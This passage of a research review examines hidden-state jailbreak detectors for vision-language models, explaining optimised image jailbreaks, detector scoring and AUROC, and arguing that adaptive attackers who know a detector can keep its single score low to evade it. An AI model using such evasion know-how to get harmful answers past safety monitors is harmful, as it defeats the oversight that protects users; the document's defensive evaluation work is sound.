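# Can adaptive attackers evade hidden-state jailbreak detectors in vision-language models?

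## How image jailbreaks, detectors and adaptive attackers work

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer such a request anyway, and in a VLM the jailbreak can be in the image.

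Two kinds of filter can block a jailbreak. A guard model is a separate model that classifies the request, the answer or both as safe or unsafe. A hidden-state detector computes a score from the protected VLM's internal activations as it processes the request, without a second model. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), for instance, proposes a detector of the same name that measures how closely those activations align with words of refusal. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to pass. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can adjust an image so that the VLM gives the harmful answer without triggering the detector.

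### From the picture to the first word

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen and types "What is on the table?". *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA 1.5, a widely studied open VLM, handles such input. The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, turns each patch into a vector. A small network, called the projection or adapter, then converts each vector to the size the language model uses for words. The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix for this step, and later versions use a slightly larger network. The 576 image vectors go before the vectors for the question, and the language model processes them all as one sequence of tokens (a token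 is ordinarily a word or a piece of a word). *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents this layout as the minimal template for a VLM built around a language model.

The language model works through the sequence layer by layer, and after each layer it holds one vector for every token. That vector is the token's hidden state. Each layer updates it by addition:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

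Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l. The term a(i, l) comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and f(i, l) comes from a feed-forward network that handles one token at a time. In attention, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of the input is the only one that can draw on the entire image and question. After the final layer, the model multiplies that token's hidden state by its output matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It uses these probabilities to choose the first word of the answer.

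The logit lens applies the same output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, which gives a rough reading, in words, of what the model has computed so far. Neo and colleagues found that this partly works on images, even though the vectors that leave the adapter don't correspond to words. In the best layer for each image, which was around layer 26 of 33 on average, about 24% of the patches covering an object decoded to that object's name. The figure for the smaller Qwen2-VL model was 6.5%.

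Hidden-state detectors usually read the last input token, because whatever the model has gathered about the request must reach that position before the answer can begin. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced how image information gets there in four LLaVA models by blocking attention between chosen positions and measuring how much less probable the correct answer became. General information about the image moved into the question's tokens in the lower layers, and details of the relevant objects followed in the middle layers. The combined information reached the last token only in the higher layers. Neo and colleagues found a more direct route, from the object's image patches to the last token, but also in the middle-to-late layers. If either finding holds, a detector that reads the last token in an early layer gets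 little information about the image. Both groups used harmless questions about everyday objects, so applying these findings to attacks is an extrapolation.

A detector that reads the hidden state at the last input token can also miss attacks because that state precedes the answer. An attack could produce a harmless opening and turn harmful later. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many attacks an early check misses. Its detector, FlowGuard, compares the model's predictions for the first word of the answer when given the image alone, the text alone and both together. Extending the check to ten words hardly improved detection overall, though checking up to the third word caught 2.1% of the attacks missed at the first. None of those attacks was designed to delay the harmful content, as far as the paper's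 description shows.

### Three kinds of harmful image

The simplest harmful images are made without any computation against the model. An attacker can type a forbidden request into a picture, or have an image generator draw the harmful part of a question whose text looks innocent. Yeon and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer, on an undefended LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The rate was 38% for harmful requests put directly and 84% for FigStep, a published attack that renders the request as text in an image.

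To make an optimised image, a computer adjusts the pixels until the model's behaviour changes. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, showed that one such image could make a safety-trained model comply with a wide range of harmful instructions, including kinds that were not used to make the image. The result held on three VLMs, and images made against one model had some effect on the others. Qi and colleagues give two reasons for attacking the image rather than the text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, whereas words are discrete, and there are far more possible images than texts. A picture that takes up 32 tokens in the MiniGPT-4 model has about 10^362,507 possible versions, compared with about 10^128 for 32 words of text. A comparable text attack took roughly twelve times as much computation.

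Being free to adjust an image's pixels does not always make an attack stronger. In tests by Yeon and colleagues, the optimised image from Qi's group succeeded 51% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, much less often than the plain picture of text. But an attacker who can adjust pixels freely can also optimise them for a second aim, such as evading a detector.

The last kind of image is optimised against both the model and its detector, and only this kind is an adaptive attack on the detector. An image optimised against the model alone may happen to evade the detector, but it was not made to do so. A high detection rate on such images is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch images optimised to evade it.

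The distinction between typed or generated images and optimised ones is not always clear. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks into manipulated prompts and perturbed pixels, but one attack it covers, HADES, both constructs an image and perturbs it. Adaptive attacks differ from others in how the image is made, which nobody can determine from the finished image.

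Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on images of typed text, generated scenes and mixtures of the two, so its image scores come entirely from attacks without optimisation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, ran adaptive attacks on several detectors, including HiddenDetect and their own, MTK, but those attacks used only text. Their VLM tests instead used the same three kinds of image as the HiddenDetect tests.

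### Thresholds, false alarms and AUROC

A detector gives each request a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which a request counts as an attack. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Because the rates move with the threshold, many papers report a single number that does not depend on it. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An invented example shows what the number leaves out. Take 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, with scores from 0 to 100 that fall as follows:

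| Score | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95 | 30 | 0 |
| 90 to 95 | 0 | 10 |
| 80 to 90 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 to 80 | 70 | 0 |
| Below 50 | 0 | 950 |

Pairing each of the 100 attacks with each of the 1,000 harmless requests gives 100,000 pairs. The 30 top-scoring attacks score higher than all 1,000 harmless requests, which makes 30,000 pairs, and the other 70 score higher than 950 each, which makes 66,500. The attack therefore scores higher in 96,500 of the 100,000 pairs, an AUROC of 0.965, which most papers would call excellent. With the threshold at 55, the detector flags every attack but also 50 harmless requests, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the operator accepts only 1%, the detector can flag at most ten harmless requests, so the threshold has to rise to 90 and the detection rate drops from 100% to 30%. The 50 high-scoring harmless requests lower the AUROC by only 0.035,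 but they cause this entire drop in detection.

Operators have reason to keep a detector's false-alarm rate low. If a service handles a million requests a day and one in a thousand is an attack, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day and at most 1,000 real ones.

Published evaluations differ in how much of this they report. Jiang and colleagues report HiddenDetect's detection performance only as AUROC. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also report AUROC, but for their adaptive tests they set every threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 harmless calibration prompts. That set is too small for much stricter thresholds, since 1% of it is two prompts. Even at the 5% setting, false-alarm rates on new prompts ranged from 3% to 9%. Yeon and colleagues run FlowGuard at its default threshold and report a 2.4% false-alarm rate.

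A detector's false-alarm rate depends as much on the harmless requests used to test it as on the threshold. In the comparison by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, an older detector called HSF, a small classifier that reads the last layer's hidden states, flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. At the same threshold, it flagged 32% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. That evidence is text-only, but the choice of test set matters equally for images. A false-alarm rate measured on holiday photographs would be a poor guide to the rate on medical pictures or news footage.

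### What the adaptive attacker wants, sees and may do

An adaptive attacker tries to get a harmful answer without triggering the detector. Neither goal is hard alone. A picture of a cat passes any sensible detector, and a typed-out forbidden request often gets an answer but also a high detector score. The question is how much of one goal the attacker must give up to achieve the other.

How hard an attack is depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the model's behaviour. Papers that use the term "white-box" do not always mean that the attacker also has access to the detector. Qi and colleagues assume full access to the model and do not include a detector, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give their attacker the model, its gradients and the deployed detector.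 For some detectors, an attacker with access to the model can reconstruct much of the detector too. HiddenDetect needs no training, and Jiang and colleagues published the list of refusal words it uses, so anyone with the protected model's weights could rebuild most of it.

A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the target model and see the results, but an image made against one model can work on another. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines its black-box setting as one where the attacker has no access to the target's parameters or gradients but can train against substitute models. To get past a hidden-state detector, the transferred image would have to both draw a harmful answer from the target and shift the target's internal states in a way that evades the detector. The second effect seems likely to be harder to transfer, but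 this needs testing.

Partial access covers everything in between. An attacker may have an open model's weights without knowing which layers the operator monitors or what the detection threshold is, or may see only next-word probabilities. Defenders can have limited access too. A hidden-state detector has to run where the model's weights are, but FlowGuard needs only next-word probabilities, so Yeon and colleagues could test it on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model whose interface returns the most probable words with their probabilities.

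Evaluators usually prefer to test against white-box attackers because they are the worst case. A detector that withstands a competent white-box attack should also withstand weaker attackers. Failure is less informative, since a detector that fails against an attacker with full access may still stop one without it.

One of the remaining conditions is how much the attacker may change the image. Qi and colleagues tested attacks with and without a limit. In one version, they started from a photograph of a panda and let each pixel value change by no more than a small fixed amount, about 6% of the brightness range in their main illustration. In the other, they started from noise and allowed any pixel values. Which version is realistic depends on the situation. A user who uploads their own image to get a forbidden answer doesn't need it to look innocent unless a person reviews uploads, but someone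 who plants an image for others to pass on does. A tight limit makes the attacker's task harder, so a detector that works only under a tight limit has passed an easier test than it may appear.

Evasion also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. An attack that succeeds undetected in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one undetected success in twenty independent attempts. An operator who suspends accounts after an alarm can limit the number of attempts. One who only blocks the flagged request lets the attacker keep trying, and each block gives a black-box attacker useful information about what the detector picks up.

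### Counting undetected successes

An attacker must both draw a harmful answer and evade the detector, so evaluators need to measure the undetected success rate, the share of attempts that do both. They cannot calculate it from the attack success rate and the detection rate alone. For example, if 50 of 100 attempts draw harmful answers and the detector flags 50 attempts, the undetected success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It is 0% if the detector flags exactly the attempts that succeeded, and 50% if it flags only those the model refused and so catches no successful attacks.

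Yeon and colleagues avoid the problem by counting attempt by attempt. When FlowGuard flags an input, the system produces no answer and the attempt counts as safe; otherwise the model answers and the evaluators judge the answer for harm. The attack success rate they report for a defended model is then already an undetected success rate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use a formula instead:

undetected success rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

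Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of attempts the detector misses is more informative than looking at either factor alone, as two of their text-only results against MTK on the Llama 2 model show. In one, the attack drew harmful answers 72% of the time and MTK caught 76% of attempts. In the other, the attack succeeded 21% of the time and MTK caught 29% of attempts. The detection rates differ widely, but the products are similar, at 17% and 15%.

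The product is exact only if success and detection are independent. Without that assumption, the true figure for the first of those results could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. Two papers give reason to suspect dependence, but in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreak requests show weaker and later refusal signals than the same requests put plainly, and that attacks succeed more often where the signal peaks late. If this also holds across individual attempts, the jailbreaks that work best will tend to score lowest on a refusal-based detector, and the product will understate the danger. Yeon and colleagues report that adaptive attacks on FlowGuard could achieve success or a harmless-looking score but not both, in which case the product would overstate the danger. Counting the attempts that both succeed and evade detection would measure the true figure directly, with little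 extra work.

Counting the attacks that both evade the detector and succeed still requires judging which answers are harmful. Yeon and colleagues labelled responses using the benchmarks' own policy categories and automatic rules, and checked a random 100 by hand. The manual and automatic labels agreed on 96. With FlowGuard on LLaVA-1.5, roughly 6% to 9% of attacks that use images succeeded undetected, so a difference of two or three points between defences at that level may come as much from the judging as from the detectors.

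## The case for reading refusal signals inside the model

Monitoring a VLM's hidden states makes sense only if they contain information about harm that the answer fails to reflect. Jiang and colleagues argue that a VLM that explains a forbidden task has often moved towards a refusal in its middle layers, but that this movement fades by the time the model chooses its first word. If so, an operator would have little need to train a second model to identify harmful requests, because the protected model can already largely do so. Jiang and colleagues presented their detector, HiddenDetect, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2025, and at least four other groups have re-run it as a baseline for their own detectors.

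### From a list of words to a score

HiddenDetect starts with a list of refusal-related words. To build it, the researchers gave the VLM harmful image-question pairs, such as a picture of a weapon with "How to assemble this?", and collected the most common words in its refusals. They then applied the logit lens to the last input token and took the five highest-scoring words at every layer. They added any refusal-related words missing from the list and repeated this step until few new ones appeared.

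The published list has 20 entries, including a few word fragments. Some, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "shouldn", are typical of refusals, but "criminal", "deadly", "illegal" and "conspiracy" have more to do with the subject of a request than with declining it. The score therefore mixes a tendency to refuse with an alarming topic, and a harmless question about crime can have an alarming topic without making the model likely to refuse.

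The list becomes a vector, r, with one entry for each word in the model's vocabulary. The entry is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 otherwise. At each layer l, the logit lens turns the hidden state of the last input token into a vector of the same length, h(l), which holds a score for every word. HiddenDetect compares the two by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

F(l) = (h(l) · r) / (‖h(l)‖ × ‖r‖)

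Since r contains only ones and zeros, the numerator is the sum of the scores for the 20 listed words. The denominator adjusts for the overall size of the scores, so a layer doesn't get a higher F(l) just because all its scores are large. F(l) is high when the listed words score much higher than the rest of the vocabulary.

The researchers monitored only some layers, which they chose using twelve example prompts. Six were harmless, such as a question about which fruit lies to the right of the plums in a picture. The other six were harmful. Four of these relied on a picture, usually one with typed words in it, and two were text-only jailbreaks. For each layer, the researchers calculated the difference between the average F for the harmful prompts and the average for the harmless ones. The monitored range runs from the first layer where this gap is larger than in the final layer to the last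 such layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the version of LLaVA they used, the range was layers 16 to 29.

The final layer is a sensible baseline because it determines the first word of the model's answer. On this measure, any earlier layer with a larger gap separates harmful examples from harmless ones better than the final layer does. Jiang and colleagues found that the gap grew through the middle layers and shrank towards the end. If it had kept growing to the last layer, the detector would have added nothing to the model's own refusals.

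HiddenDetect scores a request by the area under the curve of F across the monitored range of layers. It calculates this area with the trapezoid rule, averaging the values of F at each pair of neighbouring layers and adding up the averages. It trains no classifier and needs only the pass through the model before any answer.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of six words, two of them on the refusal list. At layer 18, the last input token gives the two listed words scores of 3 and 1, and the other four words 2, 1, 1 and 0. The listed scores sum to 4. The length of the score vector is √(9 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 4, and the length of r is √2, or about 1.41. So F(18) = 4 / (4 × 1.41), about 0.71. In a real model the values should be far smaller, because 20 words compete with tens of thousands. Now suppose that the monitored range is layers 16 to 20 and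 that the other layers come out as follows:

| Request | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Final layer (not scored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Harmless question | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the jailbreak, the four averages are 0.35, 0.605, 0.655 and 0.45, for a total score of 2.06. The harmless question scores 0.50. With a threshold of 1, the detector flags only the jailbreak, even though the two requests look the same in the final layer and the model would answer both.

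### Where the signal appears and fades

The invented table follows the pattern that Jiang and colleagues report from real models. Using LLaVA-1.6, they scored FigStep attacks and harmless image questions from MM-Vet, a benchmark of general VLM skills, by how far each request leaned towards the refusal words. The two groups overlapped in the early layers. By layer 10 the attacks had shifted towards refusal, and the groups were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many of the attacks scored lower than harmless questions did. This is the best single observation in favour of the approach, because it shows that a distinction present in the middle of the model is partly lost by the end.

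Pictures seem to make the problem worse. The refusal signal, which peaks late in jailbreaks generally, peaked even later when the jailbreak included a generated picture. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model has to combine the picture and text before it can work out what the request means, which leaves fewer layers for a refusal to develop. This fits Zhang, Yadav and colleagues' finding that the combined information reaches the last token only in the higher layers. Neither group tested this explanation directly, for example by checking whether attacks fail more often when the model combines picture and text earlier.

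A gap in a plot could also be a by-product that plays no part in refusing. To check, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6 by 1.1 in one version and 1.2 in another. They gave each version harmless requests that contained alarming words, paired with a harmless picture. The unmodified model refused 33 of the requests, and the modified versions refused 47 and 49, respectively. Scaling only half of the range produced 39 to 44 refusals. So these layers influence whether the model refuses. It is less clear whether they are special, because the published comparison includes no layers from outside the range, and scaling those might also change how often the model refuses.

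### The original tests

Jiang and colleagues ran HiddenDetect on three VLMs: LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM-chat-v1.1 and Qwen-VL-Chat. Two of the four datasets contain only text. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, and FigTxt combines the text of FigStep requests with 300 harmless queries that the researchers wrote for the purpose. The other two use images. MM-SafetyBench has pictures of typed text, pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion and mixtures of both, while FigImg consists of FigStep's typed pictures. The harmless side of both image tests is MM-Vet. The AUROC figures were:

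| VLM | XSTest (text) | FigTxt (text) | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigImg (images) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 |

On the two image datasets alone, the detector still averages about 0.92, 0.91 and 0.84, so the text-only datasets do not account for its high scores. GradSafe, the best rival method, examines the model's gradients instead of its hidden states and averaged 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721 over the four datasets. OpenAI's GPT-4V, used as an outside judge, averaged 0.752, 0.727 and 0.674. The detector, which uses a 20-word list and no training, beat both by a wide margin on every dataset.

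HiddenDetect's performance depends heavily on which layers it reads, as an ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) showed. On FigImg, the chosen layers gave an AUROC of 0.830. Adding up the signal over all layers gave 0.640, and using only the layers outside the chosen range gave 0.502, which is no better than guessing. The gaps were smaller on MM-SafetyBench, where the same three versions gave 0.977, 0.960 and 0.750. These results support the claim that the information sits in particular layers, at least for typed pictures. HiddenDetect therefore depends on finding the right range, and twelve prompts is a small sample for finding it.

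Those twelve prompts were also close to the test material. Two of the harmful ones show a phrase at the bottom of a picture and ask for the steps to carry it out, and a third asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep use the same formats. Someone who has never seen the attack format might choose a worse range. Jiang and colleagues call the method training-free, which is right in that it fits no classifier. But when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared detectors, they did not count HiddenDetect among the methods that work without any jailbreak examples.

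MM-Vet also makes the harmless examples easy to classify. Its questions test skills such as recognition and reading text in images, so few of them sound like a request for something dangerous. A detector can tell a typed list of methods for illegal surveillance from a question about a painting by topic alone. XSTest is the only dataset in the original tests whose safe prompts deliberately resemble unsafe ones, and it is text-only. HiddenDetect scored much lower on XSTest than on FigTxt with all three models.

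None of the pictures was optimised, which is more important for an attacker who can adjust pixels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks could get past the detector, especially by exploiting fine distinctions in the model's hidden states. They suggest adjusting the threshold dynamically in future work, but this would not help if an attack lowered the score to that of ordinary requests. In text-only tests aimed at the detector, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reduced its detection rate to 4% or less.

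### Re-runs by other groups

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also repeated the image tests, on the same versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL and with the same harmless benchmark. The AUROC figures for HiddenDetect differ from the originals, and for one of the models they differ a great deal:

| Dataset | LLaVA, original | LLaVA, re-run | Qwen-VL, original | Qwen-VL, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.997 | 0.968 | 0.910 | 0.774 |
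| FigImg | 0.846 | 0.877 | 0.764 | 0.980 |

On Qwen-VL, the dataset that was easier for the detector in the original was the harder one in the re-run. The average AUROC over the two datasets hides this because it changed little, from 0.837 to 0.877. The two groups may have drawn different samples, worded the accompanying text differently or used different layers for Qwen-VL. Whatever the cause, the detector's AUROC moved by 0.14 on one dataset and 0.22 on the other between the two implementations, so small differences between papers can't be used to rank it.

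Bias against a rival method is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. HiddenDetect averaged 0.928 on LLaVA and 0.878 on Qwen-VL over three image datasets, second only to the group's own detector, MTK, and it beat MTK on MM-SafetyBench with LLaVA. The re-run therefore supports the general claim that refusal signals separate typed and generated attacks from ordinary image questions, but casts doubt on the individual numbers.

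HiddenDetect did worse on false alarms. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the ordinary harmless questions with harmless image requests that look harmful, drawn from a benchmark called USB. HiddenDetect flagged 23.4% of them on LLaVA and 11.5% on Qwen-VL, although the group's usual setting aims for 5% false alarms on ordinary requests. Only 58% of the requests it flagged on LLaVA in this test were attacks. The five rival VLM detectors in the comparison also each flagged more than 10% of the harmless requests, and one flagged 44.5%.

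The word list is a plausible explanation, since a request that mentions weapons or fraud for an innocent reason may well raise the scores of "illegal" and "criminal" in the middle layers. But HiddenDetect flagged just 6% of text-only prompts of the same deceptive kind, compared with 5% of ordinary prompts. If alarming topics alone drove the score, it should have flagged more of the deceptive ones. Something about image requests seems to add to the problem, but no published test isolates it.

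Other groups have found still lower performance. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the widest mix of harmless requests. On a blend of text and image requests from many sources, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.901 on LLaVA-1.6, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the AUROC was 0.799 and the false-alarm rate 37%. In a separate test on LLaVA with FigStep attacks, the AUROC was only 0.577, not far above guessing, compared with 0.846 for FigStep pictures in the original HiddenDetect paper.

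A detector with a good AUROC may not be a useful filter at a strict threshold. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) set each detector's threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation examples. At that setting, HiddenDetect caught 83% of text jailbreaks and none of the FigStep pictures. An operator could loosen the threshold and accept more false alarms, but a signal that works on text and fails on pictures at the same strictness is a poor basis for a VLM detector.

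In *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested HiddenDetect on images optimised with JAMLLM, an attack that adjusts pixels to jailbreak the VLM but does not try to evade any detector. With false alarms held to 5% or less, HiddenDetect caught 34% of these attacks on LLaVA-1.5, 36% on Qwen2-VL, 61% on Janus-Pro and 65% on MiniGPT-4. Optimisation does not fully explain the low detection rates, because on LLaVA-1.5 HiddenDetect also caught only 33.5% of attacks from JailBreakV, a benchmark that includes images of typed text and generated images. It caught 55% on FigStep.

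Gan and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded against the VLM in question, which probably explains part of the gap between their results and the original ones. Jiang and colleagues describe no such filter, so their harmful examples may include many requests that the model would have refused anyway. Such requests are likely to carry a strong refusal signal and be easy to detect. An operator needs a detector for the attacks that succeed, and Jiang and colleagues report that these tend to have a late, weak signal. Gan and colleagues' lower figures are therefore the better guide to what HiddenDetect adds in practice.

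### Detectors without a word list

These results are stronger evidence against the fixed list of 20 words than against reading hidden states. The list may be a crude way to extract information that the hidden states contain. Three later detectors also read the hidden state at the last input token, before the model answers, but they learn from labelled examples what a harmful request looks like.

Hua and colleagues compare hidden states with one another, without using the vocabulary, in an approach they call Representational Contrastive Scoring. To pick a layer, they take pairs of prompts with almost identical wording, one harmless and one harmful, so that topic and style cannot explain the difference. They then measure how cleanly each layer separates the two groups, using the width of the gap between them, the tightness of each cluster, and the distance between the clusters relative to their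 spread. Middle layers separated the groups best, 14 to 16 in LLaVA-1.6 and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL. A small network, trained on about 2,000 examples, compresses the hidden state from around 4,000 numbers to 256 and pushes harmful and harmless examples apart.

The score for a new request is its distance from the harmless examples minus its distance from the harmful ones. One version, KCD, measures each distance to the 50th-nearest example of that kind. The other, MCD, groups the examples by source dataset and measures the distance to the nearest group, adjusting for how that group's examples are spread. The subtraction matters because a detector built only from harmless examples mistakes unfamiliar requests for harmful ones. When Hua and colleagues tested one such detector, JailDAM, on harmless data from new domains, including medical images, the share of its flags that were real attacks fell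 from 95% to 57%.

MCD reached an AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA and 0.981 on Qwen2.5-VL in a test that held one type of attack out of training. The test pooled text and image attacks, so these figures don't show how well MCD detects image attacks alone. MCD added computation equal to 4% to 5.5% of a single pass through the VLM. However, its false-alarm rates at the reported threshold were 15% on LLaVA and 24% on Qwen2.5-VL. Hua and colleagues expect the high AUROC to carry over to a 1% false-alarm limit, but they report no results at that limit. Both versions also failed on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, until training included five to ten such examples.

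One of their comparisons bears on whether a detector has to read the protected model's internal states. They rebuilt JailDAM, which uses image and text vectors from the separate CLIP encoder, to learn from harmful as well as harmless examples. Its AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915, slightly above HiddenDetect's 0.901 on the same test. The hidden states still gave the best result by a clear margin, but much of the improvement came from having harmful examples to compare with, which a detector can use without access to the protected model.

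Azov and colleagues at Intuit simplified the method and widened its scope. Their detector, SALLIE, also covers prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a document, web page or picture to override the application's own. They store the hidden states of about 65,000 labelled examples at every layer. For a new request, SALLIE finds the most similar stored examples at each layer (between 3 and 11, depending on the model) and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over a range of layers.

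The results depended heavily on the VLM. With Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, SALLIE caught all 646 visual attacks in the test but also flagged 11% of harmless image requests, though its threshold allowed only 0.1% on the validation data. The errors on images nearly disappeared when the researchers used settings chosen jointly for Phi-3.5 and Gemma-3 and recalibrated only the threshold for Phi-3.5. With Google's Gemma-3, SALLIE raised no false alarms on images, but it missed all 140 attacks from one source of typed-text images while catching 99% from another. The best layers for Gemma-3 were in the first half of the network for text and the second half for images, so an operator could not safely use layers chosen with text prompts to detect attacks in images.

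Azov and colleagues also tested KCD at the same strict setting. On Phi-3.5, KCD had better combined accuracy on attacks than their own detector, SALLIE, but it flagged 32% of harmless text requests, against 0.5% for SALLIE. They have an interest in promoting SALLIE, and their figures for KCD varied between training runs. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that adjusting the threshold is enough to give a detector with a high AUROC a low false-alarm rate.

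Gan and colleagues looked for the part of the network that prevents a refusal, rather than for traces of a refusal. Using successful jailbreaks, they searched each layer's output for a small set of numbers, which they call neurons, whose suppression makes the model begin with "Sorry" instead of "Sure". Suppressing less than 2% of the neurons was enough in their standard settings. Their detector, JDJN, reads these neurons from every third or fifth layer and passes them to a linear classifier.

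The search also produced some of the strongest evidence that a jailbroken model can still refuse. Without intervention, the probability that the model would open with "Sorry" was close to zero. Suppressing the selected neurons in a single layer raised that probability to about 0.20 on Janus-Pro and to between 0.25 and 0.46 on LLaVA-1.5, while suppressing five times as many randomly chosen neurons left it at 0.005 or below. The ability to refuse doesn't guarantee, however, that a refusal signal is visible to a detector while the attack is working.

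JDJN was trained on JailBreakV attacks and MM-Vet questions. It caught 94% of the optimised JAMLLM images on LLaVA-1.5 and 85% on Janus-Pro, although its training data contained no such images. HiddenDetect caught 34% and 61% of the same attacks. The false alarm rate on LLaVA was at most 2.2% for each of five kinds of harmless request, including screenshots of software interfaces.

JDJN's performance depended heavily on its training data. When FigStep was the only source of attacks, detection of the optimised images on LLaVA fell from 94% to 52%. When multiple-choice image questions were the only harmless examples, JDJN flagged 35% of ordinary text prompts. It also raised more false alarms on prompts designed to look harmful, which Gan and colleagues regard as a stress test rather than typical traffic. JDJN still caught 90% of images optimised to evade it, but Gan and colleagues designed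 that attack themselves.

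## The case that an informed attacker can hide from these detectors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker can easily evade any detector that applies a fixed test to a fixed part of the model's internal state. They support this partly with a geometric argument, but mainly with an experiment published in June 2026, in which attackers who knew the detector cut the detection rates of HiddenDetect and three other published detectors to between 0% and 28%. The attacks used only text.

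### Why one score leaves room to hide

In a model the size of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The simplest detector multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold t:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ > t

To evade this detector, an attacker only has to keep one total below t, and the hidden state can vary in 4,095 independent directions without changing that total. HiddenDetect's calculation is more complicated, but it also produces a single number. It reads the last input token at 14 layers of LLaVA-1.6, which together hold 14 × 4,096 = 57,344 numbers. Even keeping the refusal signal low at each layer separately would impose only 14 conditions on those numbers.

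SaP, another detector in the experiment, learns many flat boundaries around the hidden states of safe requests at one layer and flags any request whose hidden state falls outside them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that this region is still very large when the space has thousands of dimensions, so an attacker can search inside it for a harmful answer. They add that the layers where harm shows most clearly differ between models, and even between requests to the same model. A detector that always reads the same layers will therefore miss some of the evidence.

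Having many spare directions helps an attacker only if the model can give the harmful answer without the property that the detector measures. Take an invented model whose hidden state has two numbers, and a detector that flags a request when the first number is above 5. Suppose the model answers a harmful request whenever the second number is above 3. A jailbreak that produces (8, 4) gets an answer but is flagged, while one that produces (2, 4) gets an answer without being flagged. Now suppose instead that the model answers a harmful request only when the first number is above 5. The detector then flags every harmful request that the model answers, however many other numbers the hidden state contains.

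An attacker also cannot choose a hidden state directly, only the words or pixels that produce it. The hidden states that real inputs produce fill only a small part of the space. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For some of their models, an average input used about 100 of roughly 16,000 features, and similar inputs shared most of their features. The attacker therefore has less freedom than a count of all 4,096 dimensions suggests.

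This structure also allows a stricter detector that learns where harmless inputs lie and flags anything far from them. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, one version by Chen and colleagues separated unsafe text from safe text with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 without training on unsafe examples. Those tests did not include attackers trying to evade the detector, and only such attacks can measure how much room for evasion remains.

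### Four detectors against attackers who know them

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked four detectors on two text-only models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. Vicuna is a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and the LLaVA-1.6 model in the HiddenDetect tests was itself built on a Vicuna model. The four detectors use different signals:

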